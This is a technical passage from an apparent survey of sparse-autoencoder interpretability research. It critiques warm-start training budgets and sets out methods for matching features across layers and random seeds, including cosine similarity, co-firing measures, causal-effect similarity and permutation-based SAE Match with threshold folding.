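All of these savings depend on a from-scratch SAE needing its full billion tokens. Ghilardi and colleagues do not report how good a from-scratch SAE is after 100 million. If it is already close to its final quality by then, most of the apparent speed-up does not come from the warm start.

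Stopping training earlier could save more tokens than a warm start. Training all 12 SAEs from scratch on 100 million tokens each would take 1.2 billion tokens, compared with 6.6 billion for the alternating scheme, and all 12 could still be trained in parallel.

Some evidence suggests that early stopping would do well on this measure. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs from scratch on 5 million to 500 million activations. One test site was layer 6 of Pythia-160M, the model used in the warm-start experiment. The table gives cross-entropy scores for SAEs with 16,384 features. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that selects the largest values across a batch, so the number of active features can vary between tokens.

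| Activations | JumpReLU | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.946 | 0.946 |
| 25 million | 0.955 | 0.954 |
| 50 million | 0.957 | 0.953 |
| 500 million | 0.956 | 0.961 |

With JumpReLU, which Ghilardi and colleagues also used, SAEs trained on 50 million activations did as well as those trained on 500 million, with about the same number of active features per token (142 and 138). BatchTopK SAEs continued to improve slightly and also became sparser. Scores also flattened early in the larger models that Ghosh and colleagues tested, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-8B.

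It's unclear how much shorter the small runs were, so this experiment doesn't fully supply the missing control. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of optimization steps the same for every budget and that each selected activation entered training only once. Both can't be true at their stated batch size of 2,048, because 5 million activations fill about 2,400 batches and 500 million fill about 244,000. If they kept the number of steps fixed, an SAE can be trained on less data but perhaps not in fewer steps, and T wouldn't fall. If they used each activation once at that batch size, the small runs were up to 100 times shorter, and the results are strong evidence against the claimed speed-up.

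The cross-entropy score is also lenient, as earlier comparisons showed, so it may level off while the reconstruction error is still falling. The features also keep changing after the score levels off. Ghosh and colleagues paired the features of each small-budget SAE one to one with those of the SAE trained on 500 million activations, and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and the decoder directions had a cosine above 0.7. For BatchTopK on Pythia-160M, 2% of features were shared at 5 million activations and 15% at 50 million. The low agreement is probably not due to different random starts, which can also produce it. The paper prints three example pairs, all from Gemma 2 2B, and two of them have the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless the runs had started from the same random weights.

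A warm start may have an advantage that the loss doesn't capture. If an SAE trained on 50 million activations reconstructs well while its features are still changing, a copied dictionary might supply stable features from the beginning. But these would be the neighbouring layer's features, which may not be the right ones for the new layer.

The original experiment may understate how much training a warm start saves. The listed settings reduce the learning rate over the last 20% of each run, and SAEs usually improve during that phase. The table compares from-scratch SAEs that had finished this phase with a warm-started checkpoint taken before it, 100 million tokens into a 500-million-token run. A dedicated warm-started run of 100 million tokens might have scored higher.

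A proper test would give both methods the same total number of training tokens. Split evenly across 12 from-scratch SAEs, the alternating scheme's 6.6 billion tokens would give each SAE 550 million, and its 9 billion would give each 750 million. Each run would need its own learning-rate schedule, and the comparison should use the fraction of variance unexplained at matched L0, since an SAE can improve its reconstruction by using more active features. If the from-scratch SAEs performed equally well, a warm start would save nothing on a whole model. That result is quite possible, given how flat the curves are beyond 50 million activations.

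### When a trained dictionary is a useful start

Synthetic data have known true directions, so researchers can use them to check whether starting from a trained dictionary helps. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* with classical dictionary learning, which alternates between finding the best sparse code for each sample by repeated small corrections and updating the dictionary to fit those codes. Starting from the dictionary of an SAE trained on the same kind of data gave a clear head start only when the SAE was a TopK SAE.

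The likely reason is that the other dictionaries pointed in the wrong directions. Across SAE types, the average cosine between learned and true directions ranged from 0.33 to 0.93, while the lengths were about right for all of them. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs also activated around 90% of their features, so they had hardly learned a sparse code. JumpReLU SAEs trained on language models are usually much sparser, so this result doesn't mean that copying them will fail. It does show that a trained dictionary is a good start only if its directions are close to the ones the new run needs.

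Barin-Pacela and colleagues also used the SAE's feature activations as the starting point for finding codes, with the dictionary held fixed. This did not meaningfully change how well they recovered the true features. That is unsurprising, because with a fixed dictionary and an L1 penalty the problem is convex and normally has a single solution, so a better starting point reaches the same solution sooner.

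Training an SAE also changes the dictionary, which makes the problem non-convex, so the starting point can affect which solution training reaches as well as how long it takes. This fits the scores from Pythia-160M, where the backward start at layer 3 overtook the from-scratch SAE by about 10% of the original gap while others levelled off below it. But two random starts might differ by as much, and Ghilardi and colleagues report only one from-scratch SAE per layer.

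### Larger models and recent releases

Ghilardi and colleagues expect warm starts to help more in larger models, where training takes more compute, but they tested only Pythia-160M. They later studied models of up to a billion parameters in *Group-SAE*, but with a different approach, in which several layers share one SAE.

The obvious place to use warm starts would be in training larger collections of SAEs. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained JumpReLU SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. For the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models, they covered the residual stream, attention output and feed-forward output at every layer. The smaller model alone needed 336 SAEs, because it has 28 layers with three sites each, and they used two dictionary sizes and two sparsity levels. They describe this kind of training as highly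 resource-intensive, and for the 8-billion-parameter model they covered only the residual stream at layers 0 to 8.

In describing their training procedure, He and colleagues don't mention starting one layer's SAE from another's. The *Gemma Scope* SAEs started from random directions. Neither team reports having tried warm starts, so their choices aren't evidence that warm starts fail. With 14 GPUs, He and colleagues may have preferred SAEs that could all train independently.

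Their results also suggest that a single value of f for every layer is too simple. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, SAEs on the residual stream preserved most of the model's performance in the first two layers, did much worse in layers 2 to 4, and then gradually improved with depth. If the same settings produce such uneven SAEs, the amount of fine-tuning a copy needs probably varies between layers too. For warm starts on a large model, stopping each layer's run when its reconstruction error levels off would be better than giving every layer a tenth of the original tokens.

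## What it means for two layers to have the same feature

Unlike a warm-started SAE and its parent, separately trained SAEs don't share a feature numbering, so researchers have to decide when a feature at layer 8 counts as the same as one at layer 7. The two features might have similar decoder directions, have similar encoder directions, fire on the same tokens, or change the model's output in the same way when removed. These properties tend to occur together, but none of them guarantees the others, so a claim that a feature "persists" depends on which property the researcher measured.

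### Similar directions

The decoder cosine needs only the SAEs' weights, which makes it the cheapest comparison. For feature j at layer 7 and feature k at layer 8, with decoder columns d_j and d_k, it is

cos(d_j, d_k) = d_j·d_k / (‖d_j‖‖d_k‖)

If d_j = (1, 0) and d_k = (0.8, 0.6), their cosine is 0.8. The encoder cosine uses the same formula on the two encoder rows. For example, the rows (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96.

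Researchers often count two features as a match if their directions have a cosine of 0.7 or more. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, so chance alone does not produce a match. The standard is still loose, because only 49% (0.7²) of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

The decoder cosine also doesn't measure when the features fire. Suppose the layer 7 SAE has a feature for Jordan the basketball player, the layer 8 SAE has one for Jordan the country, and both write along the model's direction for the word "Jordan". Their decoder cosine is 1, yet they never fire on the same token. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two SAEs can reconstruct the same activations exactly and still contain a pair of features that have a decoder cosine of 1 but never fire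 together, or a pair that have a cosine of 0 but always fire together.

The encoder cosine is more closely related to when features fire, since a feature's encoder row determines how strongly it responds to an activation. But the cosine doesn't account for the bias or the threshold. If two features have the same encoder row (1, 0) and zero bias, but thresholds of 0.5 and 2, their encoder cosine is 1, yet the activation (1, 0) switches on only the first. The rows are also applied to different activations at different layers, so features with identical rows can fire on different text.

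Both cosines assume that neighbouring layers use directions in the same way. Suppose the model erases a direction u wherever it occurs between layers 7 and 8 and writes the same information along a perpendicular direction v. The features for u and v fire on exactly the same tokens, but their decoder cosine is 0, so a cosine match would show one feature vanishing and an unrelated one appearing. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) had this worry about decoder cosines in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*. Their early results with the measure were also unpromising, and they used firing patterns instead.

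### Firing on the same tokens

Balcells and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small and used four measures to compare every feature with every feature in the next layer. Pearson correlation uses the activation values h_j and h_k. The other three use only whether each feature is on, meaning its activation is at least 20% of its own maximum. A single activation value would not work as the cut-off for all features, because some features never reach values that others almost always exceed.

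For the examples below, suppose the earlier feature is on for 50 of 1,000 tokens, the later one for 40, and both for 36.

| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard overlap | tokens with both on / tokens with at least one on | 36/54 = 0.67 |
| Sufficiency | tokens with both on / tokens with the earlier one on | 36/50 = 0.72 |
| Necessity | tokens with both on / tokens with the later one on | 36/40 = 0.90 |
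| Pearson correlation | covariance of h_j and h_k / product of their standard deviations | 0.80, if each feature always fires at one strength |

Necessity and sufficiency are useful when a feature becomes more specialised. In one chain of related features, Balcells and colleagues found a layer 2 feature for the word "evidence" in any context and a layer 4 feature for evidence in court. If the general feature fired on 100 tokens and the legal one fired on 20 of those and no others, necessity would be 1, while sufficiency and Jaccard overlap would both be 0.2. A low Jaccard overlap could therefore mean either that a feature has narrowed or that the match is poor.

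Measuring correlations between sparse features also requires a lot of text. With 2 million tokens, at least 96% of the feature pairs between layers 4 and 5 fired together ten times or fewer, and with 10 million tokens the figure was still 86%. Most of these pairs are presumably unrelated, but a high correlation between two rare features may be based on only a few tokens.

Two features can fire on exactly the same tokens and still represent different things. If every capitalised word in the test text happened to be a surname, a feature for capital letters and a feature for surnames would fire identically. Two features can also score as unrelated on every measure in the table because one fires on "doctor" and the other on "physician", even though the words have similar meanings.

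*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) relaxes the requirement for identical tokens. It represents each feature by the contexts that activate it most strongly, weighted by activation. To compare features from two layers, it takes the model's activations for both sets of contexts from a single layer, then computes the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one weighted set into the other. "Doctor" and "physician" would be close, and multiplying all of a feature's activations by a constant does not change the distance. Cao and colleagues argue that decoder directions are misleading when layers are more than one step apart, and they report more accurate matches than decoder directions gave for both neighbouring and distant layers. A small distance shows only that the contexts are alike,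 so the capital letters and surnames would pass this test too.

### The same effect when removed

To remove feature j, one subtracts its contribution h_j d_j from the activation a and runs the rest of the model, F. The effect on the output is

e_j = F(a − h_j d_j) − F(a)

Suvorikova and colleagues compare two such effects, averaging over inputs:

causal similarity = E[e_j·e_k] / √(E‖e_j‖² E‖e_k‖²)

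If removing one feature changes two logits by (2, 1) and removing the other changes them by (1, 2), the similarity on that input is 0.8.

When the removed contributions are small and F behaves like multiplication by a fixed matrix J, this splits into two factors:

causal similarity ≈ ρ · cos(J d_j, J d_k), where ρ = E[h_j h_k] / √(E[h_j²] E[h_k²])

The first factor, ρ, measures how much the two features fire together. It resembles Pearson correlation but does not subtract the means. If ρ is 0.8 and the cosine between the transformed directions is 0.9, the causal similarity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Since a cosine can't exceed 1, the causal similarity can't exceed ρ. Even perpendicular directions can have identical effects if J maps them to the same output.

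Suvorikova and colleagues derive this for two SAEs at the same place in the model. The algebra also works for two layers if each direction is multiplied by its own layer's map to the output, giving J₇ d_j and J₈ d_k. This would detect the information that moved from u to v. Without u at layer 7, the model doesn't produce v from it, so removing either one leads to roughly the same output.

A removal test can also mislead. If two features carry the same information, removing one may change little because the other compensates. Removing the same feature at different layers can also have different effects. A feature that passes unchanged from layer 7 to layer 8 may feed the computation between them. Removing it at layer 7 disrupts that computation, which has already happened by layer 8, so the two effects can differ even though the feature is the same by every other standard.

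Balcells and colleagues used removal to test whether the earlier feature drives the later one, which is a slightly different question. They removed the earlier feature and measured the change in the later feature's activation. More similar pairs showed larger changes on average for all four similarity measures, but the relationship was weak, and weakest for Jaccard overlap.

### Strong matches and single-token features

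Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested whether a strong geometric match between two features means that they represent the same thing. They compared short descriptions of the features written by a language model, scoring their similarity with sentence embeddings, which place texts of similar meaning close together.

They measured the match itself with a persistence score,

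Z = (s − μ) / σ

where s is the pair's similarity across layers, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for random pairs of vectors. With s = 0.5, μ = 0.1 and σ = 0.04, for example, Z is 10. In GPT-2 small, pairs with Z above 50 had an average description similarity of 0.68, against 0.16 for pairs with Z below 5. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 0.61 and 0.32.

The cut-off of 50 is hard to interpret. Cosines between random directions in 768 dimensions have a standard deviation of about 0.036, so even two identical directions, with a cosine of 1, would be only about 28 standard deviations above zero. Cho and colleagues must have used a narrower reference distribution, and readers would need its standard deviation to convert the cut-off into a decoder cosine.

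The researchers also inspected the strong pairs and found mostly single-token features, which respond to one word and its variants. The examples are names such as "Cruz", "Matt" and "Scott", and each pair's descriptions at layers 5 and 6 mention the same name. "Single-token" must be used loosely here, because only two features at layer 5 of GPT-2 small and two at layer 6 meet the paper's strict definition.

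Cho and colleagues' explanation for the pattern is that a word's identity stays fixed as the model processes it, while a feature that depends on context has to change as context accumulates. Between layers 0 and 1, single-token features had an average Z of 10.7, compared with 4.0 for the rest. A likely mechanism is that the token's embedding stays in the residual stream. The decoder directions of single-token features had an average cosine of 0.67 with the embedding of their token, compared with 0.39 for other features.

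These features are also unusually easy to describe. Among single-token features, 64% of the descriptions contained the token itself, compared with 8% for other features, and two descriptions that both contain "Cruz" will look alike. The gap between 0.68 and 0.16 is therefore good evidence that strong matches preserve meaning for names and similar words, but much weaker evidence for features that depend on context, which are usually the ones a researcher wants to follow through the layers.

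Description similarity can also be low because a description is bad. Balcells and colleagues found a layer 3 feature described as "names followed by a country or position" that had a correlation of 0.998 with a layer 4 feature for the string "aur". The layer 3 feature turned out to respond to "aur" as well.

### The seed baseline

Two SAEs can also fail to match because of chance differences in training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained TopK SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the features one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

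They found that two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on the feed-forward output at layer 6 of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. A blog post by EleutherAI, the research group where both work, reports 53% for what looks like the same experiment. The blog post's definition doesn't require the two pairings to agree, but that can't explain much of the difference, because the 0.7 threshold already excludes over 99% of the features on which the pairings disagree. The baseline for this model is therefore around half, with an unexplained gap of 11 points between the two reports.

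Paulo and Belrose found that only 30% of features were shared in Llama 3 8B, using SAEs with 131,072 features. Dictionary size may matter as much as model size, since wider SAEs also agreed less in Pythia-160M. Allowing more active features per token also lowered agreement, while training longer raised it. Earlier work on GPT-2, which used smaller ReLU SAEs, had found more than 90% of features shared.

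Features that two SAEs don't share can still be interpretable. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted where it fired with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The feature matched to it in the other SAE had an alignment of only 0.10. Even when nine SAEs were compared, about 35% of the features in one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

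Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated the chance of reappearing for each feature separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature had a counterpart with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. The average was about 75%. This is a more lenient test than Paulo and Belrose's, because it ignores the encoder and lets several features share a counterpart. The type of SAE made a large difference:

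| SAE type | Active features per token | Reappear in at least 95% of seeds | Reappear in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

More training did not solve the problem. Even after 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the TopK features almost never reappeared.

A feature at one layer may lack a match at the next because of chance in SAE training rather than any change in the model. Suppose 40% of the features at layer 7 have a match at layer 8, and 50% have a match in a second SAE trained on layer 7. Half the features would then lack a match even within the same layer, so only the drop from 50% to 40% needs to be explained by depth. Gerasimov and colleagues found that in GPT-2, the features with matches at the next layer were mainly those that also reappeared across seeds, as we would expect if many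 missing matches were due to chance.

Features that have no match in another SAE may still span the same subspace as that SAE's features. Suppose one SAE has four perpendicular directions e₁ to e₄, and another has four perpendicular combinations of them, such as (e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄)/2 and (e₁ + e₂ − e₃ − e₄)/2. Both sets span the same four-dimensional space, but the cosine between any direction in one set and any direction in the other is 0.5 or −0.5, so no features match at a threshold of 0.7. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of one SAE lay largely in the same subspace as those of another, even though the individual directions differed.

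Sharing a random seed can also make layers look more alike than they are. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Features at different layers may therefore match partly because they began as the same random directions, and a warm start gives them even more in common. A fair baseline has to treat seeds the same way as the comparison between layers.

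### Different training data

The training text also affects matching. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs on five text distributions, using two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. Each pair of distributions shared between 26% and 59% of features. With principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions in data, pairs usually shared none and never more than 15%.

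Their theory is that an SAE first learns the most common features in its training data and adds rarer ones as its dictionary grows. Two SAEs should then share the features that occur often in both datasets. Two results are consistent with this. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features also appeared in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features, and in GPT-2 the unstable features fired less than half as often as the stable ones.

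SAEs being compared across layers should therefore train on the same text. Otherwise a feature may lack a match only because it was rare in one dataset. Peng and colleagues also point out that no SAE can separate two properties that always occur together in its data, so a narrow dataset can merge features at one layer that a broader dataset keeps separate at another.

### Removing a match from another seed's SAE

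Cosines are only a stand-in if the aim is to edit a model, since what matters then is whether two features do the same thing. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), Li tested this on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, with SAEs trained on the same layer from different seeds. Li removed a feature, separately removed its one-to-one match by decoder cosine, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output, δ and δ′:

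output error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

The sums run over a set of images, and a pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. If the first removal changes the output by (4, 0) and the second by (3, 1), the error is 2/16, or 0.125, and the pair passes. If the second removal has the same effect as the first but at half the size, the error is exactly 0.25, and the pair just passes.

| Setting | Passed in a sample of 512 | Passed in the full set of 2,560 | Pass rate when both cosines exceed 0.7 |
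|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 54 | 304 | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 230 | 1,057 | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 356 | 1,790 | 89% |

When Li shuffled the matches within the smaller samples, none of the 1,536 shuffled pairs passed in any setting, so the original passes were not due to chance. But between 11% and 41% of the pairs with both cosines above 0.7 had clearly different effects, so the usual threshold for a shared feature is too low to show that two features do the same thing.

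The contributions of the two features at the edited layer show why. Their relative error, measured in the same way, is

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the decoder cosine, ρ measures firing together as before, and r is the size of the match's activations relative to the original's. For given c and ρ, the error is smallest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)². Getting below 0.25 therefore requires cρ to be at least 0.87. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 has an error of at least 0.51 even if the two features fire in perfect proportion.

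Stricter thresholds, a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71, did much better. They wrongly predicted the outcome for at most 3.4% of pairs and the layer error for at most 1.3%. The decoder cosine isn't enough by itself, though. Li also made copies of the SAEs in which every feature kept its decoder direction but received another feature's encoder row and bias. All the decoder cosines were exactly 1, but none of the 640 pairs passed.

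In the three settings, no pair passed if either of its cosines was 0.7 or lower. Weighted combinations of all the second SAE's features rarely helped, and at most 11 of these weak matches passed in any setting. Two SAEs can therefore cover the same subspace, as in GPT-2, even when neither can reproduce the effect of the other's individual features.

These results concern seeds in image models, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold between layers of a language model. A low cosine similarity is also weaker evidence of a difference between features across layers than across seeds. Two SAEs trained on one layer reconstruct the same activations, but a model can move information to a new direction from one layer to the next, so two features can have a low cosine similarity and the same effect.

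## One-to-one matching by permutation

A similarity measure scores only one pair of features at a time, so matching a whole dictionary to the next layer's also requires a rule for choosing pairs. Pairing every feature with its most similar counterpart can use the same counterpart twice. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) avoids this with SAE Match, which treats the next layer's features as the same features in a different order. The method looks for the order that makes the two SAEs' weights most alike, and it works from the weights alone, without any text.

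### The assignment problem

Suppose features 1, 2 and 3 at layer 7 have these decoder cosines with features A, B and C at layer 8:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Feature 2 | 0.85 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Feature 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs features 1 and 2 with A and leaves B without a partner. Greedy matching takes the highest cosine first, so it pairs feature 1 with A. It then pairs feature 3 with C, which leaves feature 2 with B at a cosine of 0.3, for a total of 1.8. The best one-to-one matching pairs feature 2 with A and feature 1 with B, its second-nearest neighbour. This lowers feature 1's cosine by 0.1 but raises feature 2's by 0.55, so the total rises to 2.25.

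Two sets of three features can be matched one-to-one in only six ways, so it is easy to check them all. This is infeasible with 16,384 features per set, but finding the best matching is a linear assignment problem, which exact methods such as the Hungarian algorithm solve in polynomial time. *Model Merging* (2026) explains this for the related task of combining networks. The number of steps grows at worst with the cube of the number of features, which gives about 4 trillion steps for 16,384 features.

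SAE Match minimises squared distance instead of maximising cosine. Let d_j be the decoder columns at layer 7, g_k those at layer 8, and π(j) the partner of feature j. The total distance is

Σ‖d_j − g_π(j)‖² = Σ‖d_j‖² + Σ‖g_π(j)‖² − 2 Σ d_j·g_π(j)

A permutation uses every feature exactly once, so the first two sums are the same for every pairing. Minimising the distance therefore means maximising the sum of dot products, which equals the total cosine when all the columns have length one. In the example, the greedy pairing has a total squared distance of 6 − 3.6 = 2.4 and the best pairing has 6 − 4.5 = 1.5.

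### From whole networks to SAEs

Balagansky and colleagues took the idea from work on merging networks. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) used the fact that swapping two hidden units, along with their weights, leaves a network's output unchanged. Two networks trained separately on the same task might therefore differ mainly in the order of their units. Ainsworth and colleagues reordered one network's units to match the other's, then blended the weights. For two image classifiers, the loss did not rise along the straight line between the matched sets of weights.

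One method from Ainsworth and colleagues compares only weights and usually takes seconds to a few minutes. It is approximate because reordering one layer's units also reorders the next layer's inputs, and they prove that the exact problem is NP-hard for networks with more than two weight matrices. The method improves the order of one layer at a time while holding the others fixed, which makes each step an ordinary assignment problem.

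An SAE has only two weight matrices and one hidden layer. Its inputs and outputs are coordinates of the residual stream, which keep their order from layer to layer. A single permutation therefore reorders the encoder rows and decoder columns together, and the best pairing maximises

Σ (e_j·r_π(j) + d_j·g_π(j))

where e_j and r_k are the encoder rows at the two layers. This is still one assignment problem with an exact solution.

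The comparison with whole networks is also loose because SAEs at different layers reconstruct different activations, while two networks trained on the same task could in principle differ only in the order of their units. An exact solver finds the highest-scoring pairing even if many features have no real counterpart.

### Threshold folding

In the JumpReLU SAEs that Balagansky and colleagues used, the average threshold rises with the length of the residual stream. Decoder columns of length one hide this growth. They therefore move each feature's threshold into its weights before matching:

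e → e/θ, b → b/θ, d → θd, θ → 1

Here b is the feature's encoder bias. The rescaling leaves the SAE's output unchanged. For example, with θ = 0.5, a value of 0.9 before the activation function becomes 1.8, which passes the new threshold of 1. Multiplying it by the shortened decoder column gives 1.8 × 0.5d = 0.9d, the same contribution as before.

The squared lengths still add up to the same constant for every permutation. If φ_k are the thresholds at layer 8, matching the folded decoders therefore maximises

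Σ θ_j φ_π(j) cos(d_j, g_π(j))

so folding weights each cosine by the product of the two thresholds. Features with high thresholds count for more, and features with similar thresholds tend to pair up. Suppose each layer has two features, with thresholds of 1 and 3. Features with equal thresholds have a cosine of 0.6 and the others have 0.7. Without folding, the unequal pairs win by 1.4 to 1.2. With folding, the equal pairs score 1 × 0.6 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.0 and the unequal ones 3 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.7 = 4.2, so the equal pairs win.

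The formula only partly supports Balagansky and colleagues' explanation that folding corrects for growing activations. If growth multiplied every threshold at layer 8 by the same factor, the total for every possible pairing would grow by that factor too, and the best decoder pairing would stay the same. Only differences between thresholds within a layer can change it. Uniform growth has an effect when the encoder is included, because it makes the decoder terms larger and the encoder terms smaller.

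The paper's first evidence for folding is that folded matching gives a lower squared distance between folded weights. That is close to guaranteed, since folded matching minimises this distance. More informative evidence is that a language model rated the descriptions of folded matches as more alike, and that the paired features were more likely to fire together.

*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, found less benefit from folding. The team used matches between layers 14 and 15 of the same model to predict the later layer's activations. Folding had almost no effect on the permutation unless they also matched the encoder biases, but it was useful after matching, for converting activations from one layer's scale to the other's.

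### Results on Gemma 2 2B

The main experiments use one Gemma Scope SAE, with about 16,000 features, for each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. Balagansky and colleagues took descriptions of the features, written by a language model, from the website Neuronpedia. GPT-4o mini then scored the descriptions in each matched pair of features as different (1), possibly similar (2) or the same (3). One experiment used about 1,600 of these scores, covering 100 chains of matched features over 16 layers.

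Leaving the features in their original order gave larger distances than matching them, so the dictionaries don't keep the same order from layer to layer.

Almost no pairs in the early layers were judged "same", and the number began to rise after layer 10. The probability that matched features fired together followed a similar pattern but never fell to zero, so some early matches were informative even where the descriptions disagreed.

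Balagansky and colleagues mainly blame differences in L0. The SAEs for layers 0 to 5 have L0 values of 102, 108, 141, 59, 125 and 68. A permutation cannot change how many features are active, so from layer 3 to layer 4 it supplies about 59 active features where layer 4's own SAE would use 125. From layer 2 to layer 3, it supplies about 141 where layer 3's would use 59. When they chose SAEs with more even L0 values, the matches predicted the next layer's activations much better.

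That can't be the whole explanation, because L0 stays between 68 and 77 from layer 5 to layer 10, where "same" verdicts were still rare. Balagansky and colleagues also suggest that early features may respond to several unrelated things, which would make their descriptions unreliable. Or early layers may actually change the features more, as the erasing updates in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B would suggest.

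The experiments use only one SAE per layer, so they have no seed baseline. Some of the failed matches may therefore come from the chance differences in training that Paulo and Belrose measured.

### Is a small distance a good match?

Balagansky and colleagues also sorted the matched features between layers 19 and 20 by the distance between their decoder columns. Descriptions were similar for pairs with small distances but not for pairs with large ones. GPT-4o mini's evaluations of matches across three pairs of layers showed the same tendency. But the range of distances differed between layers, so no single cut-off separates good matches from bad ones.

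Folding makes even comparisons within a layer harder. For two folded decoder columns with thresholds θ and φ and cosine c, the squared distance is

(θ − φ)² + 2θφ(1 − c)

If both thresholds are 1 and the cosine is 0.5, the distance is 1.0. If both thresholds are 5 and the cosine is 0.95, the distance is 2.5, although the second match is much better. To discard poor matches, it is therefore better to rank them by cosine, or by the distance divided by θφ.

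The encoder contributes little to SAE Match. Between layers 19 and 20, matching on decoder columns alone did about as well as matching on both sets of weights, while matching on encoder rows alone did poorly. Balagansky and colleagues leave the reason to future work, but the scale of the weights may be part of it. They observe that folding shrinks the encoder distances and enlarges the decoder distances, which implies that thresholds are mostly above 1. The decoder distances then dominate the combined score, so adding the encoder can hardly change the result. Scale does not explain why the encoder does poorly by itself.

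### Following a feature through several layers

A permutation from layer 10 to 11 and another from layer 11 to 12 combine into one from layer 10 to 12:

P(10→12) ≈ P(11→12) P(10→11)

If feature 5 at layer 10 matches feature 900 at layer 11, and feature 900 matches feature 42 at layer 12, the composed permutation pairs feature 5 with feature 42. The alternative is to match layers 10 and 12 directly.

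Balagansky and colleagues used both methods to match features from layers 10, 12 and 20 to every later layer. The similarity of the descriptions fell gradually but remained substantial for about five layers. Composed permutations did well over short distances, especially late in the model, but diverged from the direct ones over longer distances.

Errors accumulate in a composed permutation. If each step were right 90% of the time and mistakes were independent, 59% of five-step paths would be right at every step. A composed path also can't end, so if feature 5 has no counterpart at layer 12, the permutation still assigns it a partner there, and the path continues from that partner through the rest of the model. Direct matching avoids the accumulation, but it depends on a feature's direction changing little between the two layers being matched.

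### Skipping a layer

Matching can also be tested by using it to predict activations. Balagansky and colleagues encoded the activation at layer t, reordered its feature activations f and decoded them with the next layer's SAE:

x̂(t+1) = W_dec(t+1) P f(x(t)) + b_dec(t+1)

They then ran the rest of Gemma on this prediction, skipping the computation between the two layers. With folded weights, the procedure also rescales each activation. If a feature has an activation of 6 and a threshold of 2, and its partner has a threshold of 3, the rescaled activation is 6/2 × 3 = 9. Laptev and colleagues found this scale correction useful.

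From layer 10 onwards, skipping a layer this way raised the model's prediction loss only slightly. It worked best on general web text and less well on code at the last layer. Balagansky and colleagues conclude that matched features have similar meanings.

A control experiment weakens this conclusion. It decodes the features with layer t's own decoder and passes that reconstruction on, which skips the layer without matching anything. Folded matching only equalled this control in the later layers and did worse in the early ones. The small loss therefore mostly reflects how little the skipped layers change the residual stream. If the partners had captured how each feature's direction changes, the next layer's decoder should have done better than layer t's.

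Balagansky and colleagues repeated the test for layers 20 and 21 with five SAEs per layer, each with a different sparsity. The matched features explained the largest share of variance at an L0 of about 70, while the methods without matching had no such peak. An SAE with too few active features reconstructs poorly even without matching. Balagansky and colleagues argue that when more than about 100 features are active, some have poor matches and push the prediction in the wrong direction.

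A short calculation supports this argument. Take a feature with activation h and replace its decoder direction with one at cosine c, keeping the activation the same. The squared error is

‖hd − hg‖² = 2h²(1 − c)

Leaving the feature out gives an error of h², so a match with a cosine below 0.5, considered by itself, is worse than no match. At a cosine of 0.1, the error is 1.8h². However, the prediction loss kept improving as L0 rose, so an L0 of 70 is best on only one of the two measures.

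### Features without a partner

A permutation pairs every feature at one layer with exactly one feature at the other. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features don't have exactly one counterpart. For example, a general feature for the word "evidence" might split into one for courts and one for science. The permutation can match the general feature to only one of these, so the other has to be paired with a different feature. The same problem occurs in reverse when two features merge into one.

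Features that appear or disappear between layers also receive partners. Suppose 3,000 of the 16,384 features at layer 7 have no counterpart at layer 8 and all the others are matched correctly. Then 3,000 features at layer 8 are also left over, and the solver matches the leftover features with each other. These forced matches can't be distinguished from real ones using the permutation alone.

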